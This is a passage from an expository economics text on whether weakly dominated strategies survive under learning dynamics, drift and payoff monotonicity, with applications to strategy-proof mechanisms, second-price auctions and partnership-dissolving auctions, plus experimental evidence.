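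Monotonic dynamics may fail to remove an action that is strictly dominated only by a mixture. Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, considered dynamics that meet a stronger condition, in which growth rates rank mixtures as well as single actions by payoff, and a mixture's growth rate is the average of its actions' growth rates. This condition is enough to remove such an action, and the replicator dynamic satisfies it.

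An example of the kind Viossat constructs shows how a strictly dominated action can persist. Action T yields 1 against L and 9 against R, B yields 9 against L and 1 against R, and M yields 4.5 against both. An equal mixture of T and B yields 5 against both, so it strictly dominates M. Now suppose that growth rates depend on the square root of payoffs, and that opponents alternate between L and R, spending half the time on each. The square root of the payoff averages 2 for T and B each, but 2.12 for M, so M takes over the population.

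Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, found a similar failure when the replicator dynamic runs in separate generations rather than continuously. They added a fourth action, D, to a version of rock-paper-scissors. D is never a best reply, but the shares of the other three actions move in widening cycles, so the best reply is usually rare and D does better than average. D survives from every starting point that includes it, unless the other three begin in exactly equal shares. It dies out if people can also inherit mixed strategies, because those who use a mixture that dominates D then multiply faster than those who play D.

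These examples have limited relevance to refining Nash equilibrium, because play doesn't converge in any of them. If play starts with every action in use and converges under a monotonic dynamic, the limit must be a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, near the limit, some unused or dwindling action would earn a strictly higher payoff than those in use, and its share would grow. The limit can include weakly dominated actions but not strictly dominated ones.

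Whether a weakly dominated action survives depends on how quickly the opposing actions that punish it disappear. According to *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012), the action dies out under the ordinary replicator dynamic if some opposing action that makes it strictly worse than the action dominating it always keeps at least a fixed positive share. In the entry game, Fight would disappear if at least 1% of entrants always came in.

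*Higher Order Game Dynamics* also studies learning with momentum, in which payoffs change the speed of adjustment instead of setting it directly. If players start at rest, weakly dominated actions die out under much milder conditions. In the entry game, even a brief period of entry would start a decline in the share of fighters that continued after entry had almost stopped. Once the share fell below 1/4, entering would again give a higher payoff than staying out.

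Fight would also disappear if everyone who reconsidered switched to the current best action, however small its advantage. The survival of dominated actions therefore depends on people responding weakly to small payoff differences, as in the models of control costs.

### Small but persistent drift

The deterrence equilibria in the table are stable only in a limited sense. If a few people switch to other actions, play settles near the original equilibrium but does not necessarily return to it. A series of small disturbances could therefore move the population along the line of equilibria until q fell below 1/4 and entry took over.

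Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, studied this possibility by adding drift, a small but steady flow of people into every action. In their account, a fraction of each population mistakes the game for another one when learning and picks up behaviour suited to that game. For a small drift rate δ1 among entrants and δ2 among incumbents, with confused people equally likely to take either action, the entry game becomes approximately

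de/dt = e(1 − e)(1 − 4q) + δ1(1/2 − e)

dq/dt = −q(1 − q)e + δ2(1/2 − q).

Drift has two opposing effects near deterrence. Confused entrants keep coming in, which gives incumbents a reason to acquiesce. But confused incumbents keep moving the share of fighters towards one half, which is enough to deter entry. Setting both equations to zero and letting e become small gives

δ2 / δ1 = q(1 − q) / ((4q − 1)(1 − 2q)).

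For q between 1/4 and 1/2, the right-hand side has a minimum of about 1.87, at q = 0.37. Deterrence therefore survives only if incumbents are at least about 1.87 times as noisy as entrants. If they are three times as noisy, the equation has two solutions, 0.29 and 0.45. The share of fighters returns to 0.45 after a small disturbance, but if it falls below 0.29, play moves towards entry. Only the ratio of the drift rates matters, so the result holds even when both rates are tiny.

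Gale and colleagues derived their version for a small ultimatum game. A proposer makes either a high offer, which the responder always accepts, or a low one, which she may refuse. The incentives match those of the entry game with g = 1 and l = 2, where a low offer corresponds to entry and a refusal to fighting. The proposer has less to lose, so the requirement is stricter, and responders must be about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. The planned refusal rate then settles between 0.41 and 0.5.

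All these stable points pass Velez and Brown's test. Drift moves the share of the dominated action towards one half, while payoffs push it towards zero, so the two can balance only below one half. When Gale and colleagues raised the proposer's payoff for an accepted low offer from 3 to 5, refusing half the time no longer deterred low offers, so no amount of this drift could preserve the high-offer equilibria. With g now 3 and l equal to 2, the payoff-monotone test excludes them for the same reason.

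This agreement depends on confused people choosing each action equally often. Suppose instead that confused incumbents fight 90% of the time, perhaps because fighting works well in the games they mistake this one for. Then 80% fighting can be stable even if incumbents are only about 0.36 times as noisy as entrants. Gale and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and note that drift biased towards refusal could keep offers high even after the payoff rises to 5.

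Gale and colleagues give a reason to expect more noise among responders. People are likely to attend less closely to a game when little depends on their choice, and a responder who almost never sees a low offer loses almost nothing by planning to refuse one. When noise depended on the stakes in this way, the high-offer equilibria survived. As noise became more sensitive to the stakes, the refusal rate approached one half, which is also the upper limit that logit responses select in the entry game.

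### The full ultimatum game

Gale and colleagues also simulated a game in which a proposer divides 40 units and each responder has a minimum offer she will accept. Every amount from 1 to 40 can be an equilibrium offer, but accepting every offer weakly dominates having any higher minimum. When all offers and minimums started out equally common, the replicator dynamic without drift led to an offer of 9 of the 40 units.

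With drift spread evenly over all actions, the outcome depended on which population was noisier:

| Relative noise | Usual final offer |
|---|---|
| Responders ten times as noisy | 9 |
| Equally noisy | 7 |
| Proposers ten times as noisy | 2 or 3 |
| Proposers a hundred times as noisy | 1 |

When noise depended on the stakes, the offer was 9 in all sixteen versions that Gale and colleagues tried. They warn against attaching much importance to this number, because it falls when the responders' drift shifts towards lower minimums. Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, conclude that bias in the mutations, the equivalent of drift, is the main reason for these results. Drift spread evenly over the possible demands is hardly neutral in this game, since a confused responder then demands 20.5 units on average, whereas one who follows the undominated strategy demands only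 1.

Comparing the ultimatum game with the best-shot game gives the approach some empirical support. In the best-shot game, two people contribute to a public good in turn, and only the larger contribution matters. Prasnikar and Roth found in 1992 that play in this game was consistent with the undominated equilibrium, while play in the ultimatum game was not. In Gale and colleagues' simplified version of the best-shot game, the first player contributes a lot only if the second would refuse to do so at least 89% of the time, although refusing is dominated. Few starting points lead to this equilibrium. Payoff monotonicity excludes it because the second player would have to choose the dominated action more than half the time.

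The ultimatum game is weaker evidence for either theory. Experimental subjects continue to refuse low offers they actually receive, while in simulations refusals almost vanish in the long run. Gale and colleagues attribute the observed refusals to learning that is still under way. Their simulations often reached an offer near 9 quickly and stayed there for a long time, even when drift eventually moved play to the lowest offer. But people may also refuse because they dislike unfair treatment. Refusing would then not be a dominated action, because the model's payoffs would not describe what they want.

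### Does behaviour stay payoff-monotone?

Whether learning leads to an equilibrium that passes the test depends partly on where it starts. As long as every action is in use, a monotonic dynamic can only reduce the share of a weakly dominated action relative to the action that dominates it. A dominated action that starts out no more common than the dominating one therefore never becomes more common, so the dominance inequality holds at the end of every convergent path that begins with equal shares. But a population that begins with 80% of incumbents planning to fight may never satisfy the inequality.

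There is little reason to expect the actions to be equally common at the start. Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring bargaining habits to the laboratory from outside, where refusing a poor offer can build a reputation or leave time to look for a better one. If such habits make a dominated action common at first, learning may stop before the action that dominates it becomes more common.

Starting with equal shares also does not guarantee that choices stay payoff-monotone along the path. In the last row of the entry-game table, both populations begin at 50%. Entry falls to 16% by the time fighting has dropped to 25%. From then on, entering has the higher payoff, but most entrants still stay out until fighting has fallen to about 8%. The frequencies violate payoff monotonicity throughout this period, which lasts slightly longer than the initial decline in entry. The path still ends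 at (In, Acquiesce), which passes the test. An experimenter who sampled play during the violation would correctly reject payoff monotonicity, but should not conclude that play was heading for an equilibrium that fails the test.

The replicator dynamic and the test also differ on ties. In Heller's game, where every payoff is zero, the replicator dynamic leaves any starting shares unchanged, whereas the test allows only equal shares. Drift would slowly make the shares equal only if it were evenly spread rather than biased. The rule for ties therefore needs a justification other than learning.

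Learning can keep frequencies payoff-monotone if experience improves the precision of noisy responses. Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, starts from uniform play and raises the precision of logit responses in small steps. After each step, players respond repeatedly to one another until they settle at a new logit QRE, which is always payoff-monotone. Precision keeps rising only while this process is stable. In the entry game with g = 1 and l = 3, the process is stable at every precision, so play follows the principal branch to (In, Acquiesce).

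In some other games, more precise responses make behaviour unstable, so precision stops rising and play may remain far from any Nash equilibrium. Compte uses this to explain persistent departures from equilibrium in the traveller's dilemma, in which two people claim compensation and the lower claim earns a bonus. Slower adjustment, as in the replicator dynamic, would generally be more stable and bring play closer to equilibrium. But slower adjustment also lets old habits survive and keeps the frequencies of actions from reflecting their payoffs.

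## Mechanisms in which telling the truth is a dominant strategy

Weakly dominated actions survive only where payoffs tie exactly, and such ties are common in designed games. A planner who runs an auction, assigns school places or decides on a public project can often choose rules under which participants never gain by misreporting what they want. Under these rules, there are usually many lies that give the same payoff as telling the truth.

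The planner starts from a social choice function g, which gives an outcome for every combination of the participants' preferences. She doesn't know these preferences, so she asks for them. In the direct revelation mechanism, each participant reports a type, meaning a description of her preferences, and the planner carries out whatever g prescribes for the reports. Let u_i(x | θ_i) be player i's payoff from outcome x when her true type is θ_i. The function is strategy-proof if

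u_i(g(θ_i, τ_−i) | θ_i) ≥ u_i(g(τ_i, τ_−i) | θ_i)

for every player i, every true type θ_i, every other report τ_i she could make and all reports τ_−i of the other players. Telling the truth is then a dominant strategy, because no other report ever pays more. But the inequality is weak. A lie may pay exactly as much as the truth against the reports that the others actually make, so it can be a best response, and several such lies together can form a Nash equilibrium with an outcome the planner did not want.

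Admissibility lets the planner ignore these equilibria. In *Empirical strategy-proofness*, Velez and Brown instead ask which of them payoff-monotone behaviour can approach. The answer differs between two of the best-known strategy-proof mechanisms.

### Trading houses

Top trading cycles is a mechanism for exchanging things that people already own. With two house owners, A and B, each is asked to point to the house she prefers. They swap if each points to the other's house, and otherwise each keeps her own. Pointing to the house one prefers is a dominant strategy.

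Suppose that both prefer the other's house, and give a swap a payoff of 1 and staying put a payoff of 0:

| | B points to A's house | B points to her own |
|---|---|---|
| **A points to B's house** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A points to her own** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This is Myerson's two-by-two game again. Both owners pointing to their own houses is a Nash equilibrium, but payoff-monotone owners point to the other's house at least half the time, so only the swap is an empirical equilibrium.

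Payoff monotonicity rules out the equilibrium without trade even when the owners have private information. Not trading is an equilibrium whatever the owners know about each other, because neither can bring about a swap alone. With private information, a strategy gives choice frequencies for each type, and payoff monotonicity applies to each type separately, given what that type believes. Suppose A wants to trade and thinks that B might. If B does want to trade, B points to A's house at least half the time. A therefore has a positive chance of getting the better house by pointing to it, and nothing to gain by pointing to her own, so in equilibrium she points to B's house for certain. The same reasoning applies to B, so the owners swap whenever both would gain.

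### Bidding in a second-price auction

In the second example, two bidders compete for an object that may be worth 0, 1/2 or 1 to each of them. Each bids one of these numbers. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, and a coin toss settles ties. Suppose that the object is worth 1/2 to A and 1 to B, and that both know this. The payoffs are:

| | B bids 1 | B bids 1/2 | B bids 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
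| **A bids 1** | −1/4, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| **A bids 1/2** | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| **A bids 0** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/2 |

If both bid their values, B wins and pays 1/2. When B bids 1, A gets nothing whether she bids 1/2 or 0, so she may mix the two in any proportion. Bidding 1 remains a best response for B, so all these profiles are Nash equilibria, but they differ in how much the seller receives.

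Velez and Brown use the following profile, with small ε, to show that the equal mixture survives. The expected payoffs come from the table above.

| | Bid 1 | Bid 1/2 | Bid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability | ε | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε |
| A's expected payoff | −1/4 + ε | ε/2 | ε/4 |
| B's probability | 1 − 2ε | ε | ε |
| B's expected payoff | 3/4 − ε | 5/8 − ε | 1/4 − ε/2 |

For example, if A bids 1, she ties with B with probability 1 − 2ε and loses 1/4 on average, and she wins at a price of 0 with probability ε and gains 1/2. Her expected payoff from this bid is therefore −1/4 + ε. As long as ε is below 1/4, A's probabilities have the same order as her payoffs. B's probabilities also satisfy the condition, because B most often bids 1, which gives B the highest payoff, and makes the other two bids equally often. As ε goes to zero, the profile converges to the equilibrium in which A bids truthfully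 half the time and bids 0 otherwise. The seller then receives 1/4 on average instead of 1/2.

Any higher probability of a truthful bid by A can survive in the same way, but nothing else can. Bidding 1 is dominant for B, so B does it at least a third of the time. A would therefore be worse off bidding 1 and never does. A must also bid 1/2 at least as often as 0, so she bids truthfully at least half the time, and B's only best response is 1. B therefore always wins, which rules out, for example, the equilibrium in which A bids 1, B bids 0 and the object goes to the bidder who values it less. Velez and Brown report more generally that no empirical equilibrium of a second-price auction gives the object to a bidder who values it less than another bidder does.

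The price can be far too low, though. In another of their examples, adapted here to values from 1 to 10, everybody knows that one bidder values the object at 10 and two rivals value it at 9. In one equilibrium that survives, each rival picks a bid from 1 to 9 at random, so the price is below 9 about 79% of the time and averages about 6.5.

A's low bid changes the price B pays but leaves A's payoff at zero. By contrast, an owner who prevents a swap by lying loses the house she wanted.

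### Two theorems

Non-bossiness in welfare-outcome makes this difference precise. A function has the property if no player can change the outcome without changing her own payoff:

if g(τ_i, θ_−i) ≠ g(θ), then u_i(g(τ_i, θ_−i) | θ_i) ≠ u_i(g(θ) | θ_i).

Top trading cycles satisfies it when nobody is indifferent between two houses. The second-price auction violates it because a losing bidder can change the price the winner pays.

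A weaker property allows a lie to change the outcome without hurting the player who tells it, but only if the same lie would hurt her against some other reports. Velez and Brown say that a function with this property has essentially unique dominant strategies. The second-price auction has it, because any bid other than the bidder's value leaves her worse off against some rival bids than bidding her value would. A strategy-proof function lacks the property only if some player has a second dominant report that leads to a different outcome.

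Both of their theorems rest on the lemma that a dominant action has positive probability in every empirical equilibrium. A dominant action is always a best response, so a player with K actions chooses it with probability at least 1/K.

The theorems concern all priors of a certain kind. The players all start from the same prior, which is a probability distribution over combinations of their types. It may put all its weight on one combination, so that everyone knows everyone's preferences, or it may have full support, so that every combination is possible.

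- Every empirical equilibrium of the direct mechanism gives the intended outcome with certainty, for every prior, if and only if g is strategy-proof and non-bossy in welfare-outcome.
- Every empirical equilibrium does so for every full-support prior if and only if g is strategy-proof and has essentially unique dominant strategies.

Non-bossiness is enough for the first theorem. Suppose that players with true types θ sometimes report τ in an empirical equilibrium. Player 1's report τ_1 must be a best response. The truth never gives her a lower payoff, whatever the others report, so τ_1 can do as well on average only if it ties with the truth against every combination of reports that she might face. One such combination is the others' reports in τ, so by non-bossiness, replacing her lie with the truth leaves the outcome unchanged. By the lemma, she tells the truth some of the time, so the altered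 combination of reports also occurs in the equilibrium, and we can apply the same argument to player 2. Once every lie has been replaced, the reports are θ and the outcome still hasn't changed, so g(τ) = g(θ).

For the other direction, suppose that the true types are θ, that everybody knows this, and that some player i can change the outcome by reporting τ_i without lowering her own payoff. If the others divide their probability equally among their dominant reports, and player i divides hers equally among all her best responses, which include τ_i, the result is a Nash equilibrium that sometimes gives the wrong outcome.

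The remaining step is to construct payoff-monotone play that converges to the equilibrium, for which Velez and Brown now have a shorter argument than in 2020. Each of the other players spreads a small probability ε over all possible reports, and player i follows the logit rule with precision λ, which makes her choices payoff-monotone. Since every combination of reports can now occur, the others' dominant reports give them strictly higher payoffs than the rest. They also choose these reports more often, as payoff monotonicity requires. If ε shrinks fast enough as λ grows, the payoff differences among player i's original best responses shrink so quickly that she chooses them equally often in the limit, while the probability of any other report goes to zero.

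The first half of this proof uses only the fact that the probability of a truthful report does not go to zero. It doesn't require tied actions to be equally likely, which was the least convincing part of payoff monotonicity. Redundant copies of an action can lower the probability of a truthful report, but not to zero. The objections that made the entry game's predictions fragile therefore don't affect the guarantee, though they do affect the claim that a particular bad equilibrium is plausible.

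If a function does not have essentially unique dominant strategies, the direct mechanism fails under every prior that allows the relevant types, because the harmful dominant report has positive probability for the same reason that the truth does. Such functions are rare in practice, but Brown, Park and Velez (2026) ran an experiment on people's reluctance to lie using one that Repullo constructed in 1985.

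Velez and Brown prove that a mechanism that gives every agent a dominant strategy cannot implement a bossy function for all priors, even if it asks agents to report something other than their types. Whether a mechanism without dominant strategies could do so is an open question.

### What bidders consider possible

The second theorem implies that a second-price auction works as intended when bidders can't rule out any combination of values. In the example with A and B, suppose A is no longer certain of B's value and thinks it might be 0. If it is, B bids 0 at least a third of the time, and against that bid A does better to bid 1/2 and win outright than to bid 0 and toss a coin. Underbidding now gives A a lower payoff on average, so she can't do it in an exact equilibrium, however small the loss.

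That last clause makes the theorem a weaker guide to behaviour. Let δ be the probability that B's value is 0, and suppose that only bidders with that value ever bid 0. Underbidding then costs A at most δ/4. If δ is one in a million, no real bidder would notice the loss, and payoff monotonicity would still let A bid 0 nearly half the time. The population would then be very close to a bad equilibrium of the game in which A knows B's value, even though, by the theorem, the actual game has no bad empirical equilibrium. Velez and Brown acknowledge that the guarantee may apply only to behaviour extremely close to equilibrium, and leave open how close.

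But full support is more than the auction needs. Suppose that values and bids are whole numbers. If the highest rival bid is one below a bidder's value, every underbid lowers her expected payoff, because she ties or loses where a truthful bid would have won at a profit. If it is one above her value, every overbid lowers her expected payoff, because it gives her a chance of winning at a loss. So it is enough that each bidder thinks the highest rival value could be one below her own and could be one above it, even if she rules out every other possibility.

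If bidders know more than that, they can also lower the price together without any agreement. Velez and Brown consider three bidders, two of whom value the object at 5 and know that the third values it at either 10 or 6. In one equilibrium that survives, each of the two bids 4 half the time. If only one of them bids 4, the other's bid of 5 still sets the price. But a quarter of the time both bid 4, and the price falls to 4.

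### Secure implementation and obvious dominance

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato set a stricter standard in 2007. Under secure implementation, every Nash equilibrium has to give the intended outcome, whatever the participants' preferences, when everybody knows them. By a result of Adachi, this also covers every prior. Besides strategy-proofness and non-bossiness, it requires the outcome-rectangular property:

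if g(θ_i, τ_−i) = g(τ) for every player i, then g(θ) = g(τ).

The property requires that if nobody can change the outcome by returning to the truth alone, everybody returning to it together doesn't change it either. Top trading cycles doesn't satisfy it. If two owners prefer each other's houses but both point to their own, neither can cause a swap by telling the truth alone, but they swap if both tell the truth. Payoff monotonicity makes the property unnecessary, because each owner already tells the truth part of the time.

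The table applies both standards to some well-known rules. It assumes that nobody is indifferent between two houses or two schools.

| Rule | Priors for which every empirical equilibrium works | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship: people choose one after another | all | yes |
| Top trading cycles | all | no |
| Uniform rule: rations a good when each person has an ideal amount | all | no |
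| Median voting: picks the median of the voters' ideal points | all | no |
| Second-price auction | full support | no |
| Pivotal mechanism: taxes people whose reports change a public decision | full support | no |
| Deferred acceptance: assigns students to schools by priority | full support | no |

Secure implementation excludes most rules a planner might want to use. In markets for houses, the only efficient rules that can be securely implemented are versions of serial dictatorship, and in votes where each voter has an ideal point, every securely implementable rule has a dictator. If truthful reports persist even without secure implementation, a planner who insists on it loses a lot.

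People may also fail to see that a strategy is dominant, a problem that Shengwu Li's obvious strategy-proofness (2017) addresses. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where another strategy would depart from it, the worst outcome from keeping to it is no worse than the best outcome from departing. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. While the price is below her value, a bidder who stays and plans to quit at her value gets at least zero, which is all she would get by quitting now. With sealed bids the comparison fails, because a truthful bid may win nothing while a lower bid might win the object at a very low price.

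Such differences affect behaviour. Kagel, Harstad and Levin found in 1987 that bidders commonly overbid in sealed second-price auctions but not when the price rose openly. In an experiment by Masuda and colleagues, telling bidders that truthful bids were dominant raised the share of truthful bids from 20% to 47%. Schmelzer (2018), in *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms*, found that serial dictatorship in a random order performed better than top trading cycles with randomly drawn initial owners, because more participants played their dominant strategies.

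Schmelzer's result is not direct evidence against the favourable verdict on top trading cycles, because Velez and Brown's first theorem is consistent with frequent misreporting while people are still learning. The theorem rules out only misreports that settle into an equilibrium that blocks worthwhile trades. Li's question is more useful for a planner who runs a mechanism once, with inexperienced participants.

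### Do truthful reports persist?

Velez and Brown surveyed ten experimental studies of strategy-proof mechanisms. In all ten, participants played a dominant strategy more often than they would have by choosing at random. If each study had been equally likely to fall above or below the random rate, the chance of all ten falling above it would be about one in a thousand.

Random choice is a very low benchmark. With the 2,001 possible reports in one of the mechanisms, it would pick any one of them 0.05% of the time. But the two theorems need truthful reports only to meet this benchmark. Their guarantees fail only if truthful reports almost vanish, and nothing in the survey suggests that.

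For four of the studies, which had 30 sessions in total, Velez and Brown could also calculate what participants would have earned from reports they did not make. In every session, the reports people chose paid more on average than the alternatives. This remained true in 28 of the sessions when Velez and Brown excluded all dominant reports, so people responded to payoffs even when they lied. The check is coarse because a strong preference for good reports over terrible ones would be enough to pass it.

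Field evidence suggests the same but is harder to interpret, because researchers rarely know what applicants want. Some mistakes can still be identified. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found applicants to academic programmes who declined to apply for funding even though applying could not affect their admission. Several such studies found that these mistakes are more common among applicants whom they are unlikely to affect.

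### Mechanisms that settled on untruthful play

A harder test is whether people ever settle on an untruthful equilibrium, and whether they do only where the theorems allow it. Three of the studies used bossy mechanisms with participants who knew, or could learn, what they were facing.

*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) compared two strategy-proof mechanisms, a pivotal mechanism with many Nash equilibria and another mechanism with only one, and found clear differences in how often people played dominant strategies. Participants played the pivotal mechanism in pairs for eight to ten rounds, with a new partner each time but the same payoffs throughout. They saw only their own payoffs but could learn how people in the other role behaved. Untruthful reports persisted, but by the end nearly everyone was playing a best response to the population.

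Each player in that mechanism had two dominant reports, which always paid the same. The column players used them almost equally, 36.1% and 38.3% of the time, as payoff monotonicity requires. The row players used theirs 51.1% and 19.4% of the time. Velez and Brown count this difference as a clear violation. One would also expect it if labels or positions influence people who have no other reason to choose.

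Healy (2006) studied a related mechanism for funding a public good. Groups of five with fixed preferences played it for fifty rounds. Healy concluded that play came close to Nash equilibria in weakly dominated strategies, and not to the equilibrium in dominant strategies.

Both results contradict admissibility as a description of behaviour. They are weaker evidence for the payoff-monotone test, because anyone concerned with all Nash equilibria, as Saijo and colleagues are, would also have expected trouble in a bossy mechanism. The two standards differ on rules such as top trading cycles and median voting, which are non-bossy but not secure. A sharper experiment would use such a rule, tell participants one another's full preferences, and test whether they ever settled on a bad equilibrium over many rounds.

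### Auctions with and without information about rivals

The most informative experiment varies only what bidders know. Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals’ types in standard auctions*, ran two sessions of a second-price auction with 20 participants each. In each of 30 rounds, the computer divided participants into groups of four and gave each bidder a value between 0 and 100 tokens, with each token worth eight cents. Each group then held three auctions with the same values. Bidders knew only their own value in the first auction, also knew one rival's value in the second, and knew all four values in the third. They learned the results only after all three auctions.

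If people simply play dominant strategies, information about rivals should make no difference. By the second theorem, empirical equilibrium predicts truthful outcomes in the first auction, where any combination of values is possible. In the third, it allows the price to be wrong. Velez and Brown calculated the following results for the last 25 rounds:

| | Bidders know only their own value | Bidders know all four values |
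|---|---|---|
| Highest-value bidder wins and pays the second-highest value | 74.4% | 38.4% |
| Highest-value bidder wins | 97.2% | 91.6% |
| A bidder with the second-highest value sets the price | 94.4% | 68.4% |
| Average distance of the price from the second-highest value | 1.2 tokens | 8.7 tokens |

As the worked example with A and B would lead us to expect, the object nearly always went to the right person, but the price was often wrong when bidders knew one another's values. By the second half of the experiment, almost everyone in both conditions was playing a best response to the population, so the wrong prices weren't simply the result of play that was far from equilibrium.

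The gap between the conditions also widened with experience, as bidders corrected the mistakes that could cost them money. Over all 30 rounds, the average error in the price, as a percentage of the average second-highest value, was 6.1% when bidders knew only their own values and 17.4% when they knew all four. Velez and Brown find that these errors were 1.0% and 15.1% in the last ten rounds.

These costs were small. If the three rivals bid truthfully, a bidder with a value of 50 who bids 40 loses only about 0.28 tokens, or two cents, on average. Even so, Andreoni and colleagues found that underbids fell to 2.5% of bids in the last ten rounds when bidders knew only their own values. This somewhat eases the worry that the second theorem depends on losses too small to notice, though bidders might not respond to much smaller losses, such as a millionth of a token.

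Andreoni and colleagues also ran separate sessions in which the winner paid her own bid, so that bidding one's value could never earn a profit. Depending on the information condition, between 6% and 19% of bids in those sessions equalled the bidder's value, compared with between 51% and 68% in the second-price auction. Truthful bidders in the second-price auction were therefore not just copying the number on the screen.

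These numbers overstate the statistical evidence. There were only two second-price sessions, and participants within a session repeatedly bid against one another, so their choices were not independent. The difference between the information conditions is highly significant if each participant counts as a separate observation, but not if each session does (p = 0.5). With only two sessions, no result could have been significant in the session-level test. Bidders also always played the auction with the most information last, so some of the change could come from fatigue or boredom with a set of values they had already bid on twice.

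### Spite or indifference?

When bidders knew all four values, the average price was 60.7 tokens, above the average second-highest value of 56.5. So the main error was a price that was too high, whereas in the example with A and B it was too low. When bids are in whole tokens, a losing bidder can also bid above her own value but below the winner's, which raises the price without lowering her payoff. Some of the surviving equilibria therefore have prices that are too high.

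But losing bidders concentrated their overbids just below the highest value, where they would hurt the winner most. After the experiment, 24 of the 40 participants said they had bid more than their values, and half of these volunteered that they had done so to reduce the winner's earnings. Bids just below the highest value pay a losing bidder no more than other losing bids, so choosing them more often violates payoff monotonicity, as Velez and Brown accept.

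They reply that bidders who knew only their own values showed no spite, which they find hard to square with any model in which people care about others' payoffs. This reply is not convincing, because a mild dislike of seeing others profit would produce the same difference between the conditions. Andreoni and colleagues had already pointed out that spite becomes safer once a bidder knows the likely winner's value, since she can raise the price without the risk of winning at a loss. If bidders had this dislike, their overbids were not dominated once we count everything they cared about, and so would not be evidence about dominated equilibria.

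But spite cannot explain the underbids, because a losing bidder who bids too little can only help the winner. In the last ten rounds, 12.3% of bids were below the bidder's value, by an average of 32 tokens, when everyone knew all four values, compared with 2.5% when bidders knew only their own. These underbids are the best evidence in the experiment that people keep using dominated actions that don't lower their payoff and give up those that do.

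## Auctions for dissolving a partnership

Unlike strategy-proof mechanisms, many practical procedures give participants no dominant strategy. Suppose two people own a business in equal shares and want to dissolve the partnership, so one must buy the other out. An arbitrator asks each partner for a sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the business, with ties settled by a coin toss. The winner pays the other partner the higher bid in a winner-bid auction and the lower bid in a loser-bid auction. In *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions*, Velez and Brown study the case where each partner knows what the business is worth to the other, as a divorcing couple might, but the arbitrator knows neither value.

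### The rules and the Nash range

Helen values the business at v_h = 200 and Leo values it at v_l = 100, and each bids a whole number from 0 to 150. If Helen bids 80 and Leo bids 60, Helen gets the business in both auctions. In the winner-bid auction she pays Leo 80, so her payoff is 120 and his is 80. In the loser-bid auction she pays him 60, so her payoff is 140 and his is 60. Unlike the loser of an ordinary auction, Leo cares about the price because he receives it. The earlier game between Underdog and Top Dog was a winner-bid auction with only three possible bids, in which Top Dog won ties.

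Each partner can secure half of his or her own value by bidding exactly that amount. If Helen bids 100, she either gets the business for at most 100 or receives at least 100 from Leo. Leo can secure 50 in the same way. When Helen buys the business in equilibrium, the price is therefore at least 50 and at most 100. Every whole number in this range is an equilibrium price in both auctions. A price of 75, for example, can arise as follows:

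- In the winner-bid auction, Helen bids 75 and Leo bids 74. If Helen lowered her bid to 74, she would tie and get 100 on average instead of 125.
- In the loser-bid auction, Leo bids 75 and Helen bids 76. If Leo raised his bid to 76, he would tie and get 50 on average instead of 75.

In general the price lies between v_l/2 and v_h/2, an interval that Velez and Brown call the Nash range. At any price in this range, neither partner prefers what the other gets. The partner who values the business more gets it in every equilibrium, including the mixed ones, except for possible ties that reduce the partners' combined payoff by at most one unit. The two auctions therefore have essentially the same Nash outcomes.

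Most of these equilibria involve weakly dominated bids. In the winner-bid auction, Leo's bid of 74 keeps Helen from bidding less. It doesn't affect his payoff as long as she bids 75. But if she bid 60, he would have to buy the business for 74 and be left with 26, whereas a bid of 49 would have earned him 60. The bid of 49 weakly dominates 74. In the loser-bid auction, Helen's bid of 76 keeps Leo from raising his bid, but 101 weakly dominates 76. Admissibility leaves only equilibria with a price of 50 in the winner-bid auction and a price of 100 in the loser-bid auction.

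### Why the winner-bid price stays low

An equilibrium of the winner-bid auction with a price p above 50 needs Leo to bid p − 1 often enough. If Helen cuts her bid from p to p − 1, she gains 1 when Leo has bid less than that. When he has bid p − 1, they tie, and she gets 100 on average, which is 100 − p less than before. The cut is unprofitable only if Leo bids p − 1 with probability at least

1 / (101 − p).

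Payoff monotonicity also puts an upper bound on the probability of the bid p − 1. Every bid that does at least as well for Leo as p − 1 must be at least as likely. If there are K such bids, including p − 1 itself, then p − 1 has probability at most 1/K. The price p can therefore survive only if K is at most 101 − p.

Some of these bids qualify by weak dominance. At a price of 60, for example, every bid from 40 to 58 weakly dominates a bid of 59. If we counted only bids that qualify this way, prices up to 67 would still pass.

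Velez and Brown show that lower bids matter too, although they don't dominate 59. One example is a bid of 23. If Helen bids r, between 23 and 59, Leo gets r by bidding 23. If he bids 59 instead, he buys the business for 59 and gets 41. The higher bid is therefore better for him when r is below 41 and worse when it is above 41. His gain from bidding 59 when Helen bids 38 equals his loss when she bids 44, and the other numbers between 23 and 59 pair up in the same way. If Helen bids 23 or less, or exactly 59, the bid of 23 is better. So 59 could do better overall only if Helen made the lower bid in some of these pairs more often than the higher one.

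Near the equilibrium, the higher bid in each pair earns Helen more, because Leo spreads his bids so widely that a low bid would too often lose her the business. The proof works down the scale one bid at a time. Each further bid that Leo must make at least as often as 59 gives Helen another reason to avoid the low bids, and it follows that Leo must also make the next bid down at least as often as 59.

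At a price of 60, the 37 bids from 23 to 59 do at least as well for Leo as 59, and the limit is 41. At a price of 61, there are 41 such bids and the limit is 40. So prices from 50 to 60 survive and higher ones do not. Velez and Brown complete the argument by constructing, for each surviving price, payoff-monotone play that converges to an equilibrium with that price. Only the price of 50 has a surviving equilibrium in pure strategies, because Leo has to mix at higher prices.

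In the loser-bid auction the partners exchange roles. Leo's bid sets the price, and Helen's bid just above it keeps him from raising his. But many higher bids give her at least as high a payoff, so she can't make that bid often enough to keep the price low. With a maximum bid of 150, the calculation mirrors the previous one, and prices from 90 to 100 survive. A price of 75, which would split the 50 units between 50 and 100 equally, survives in neither auction.

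### How large the bias is

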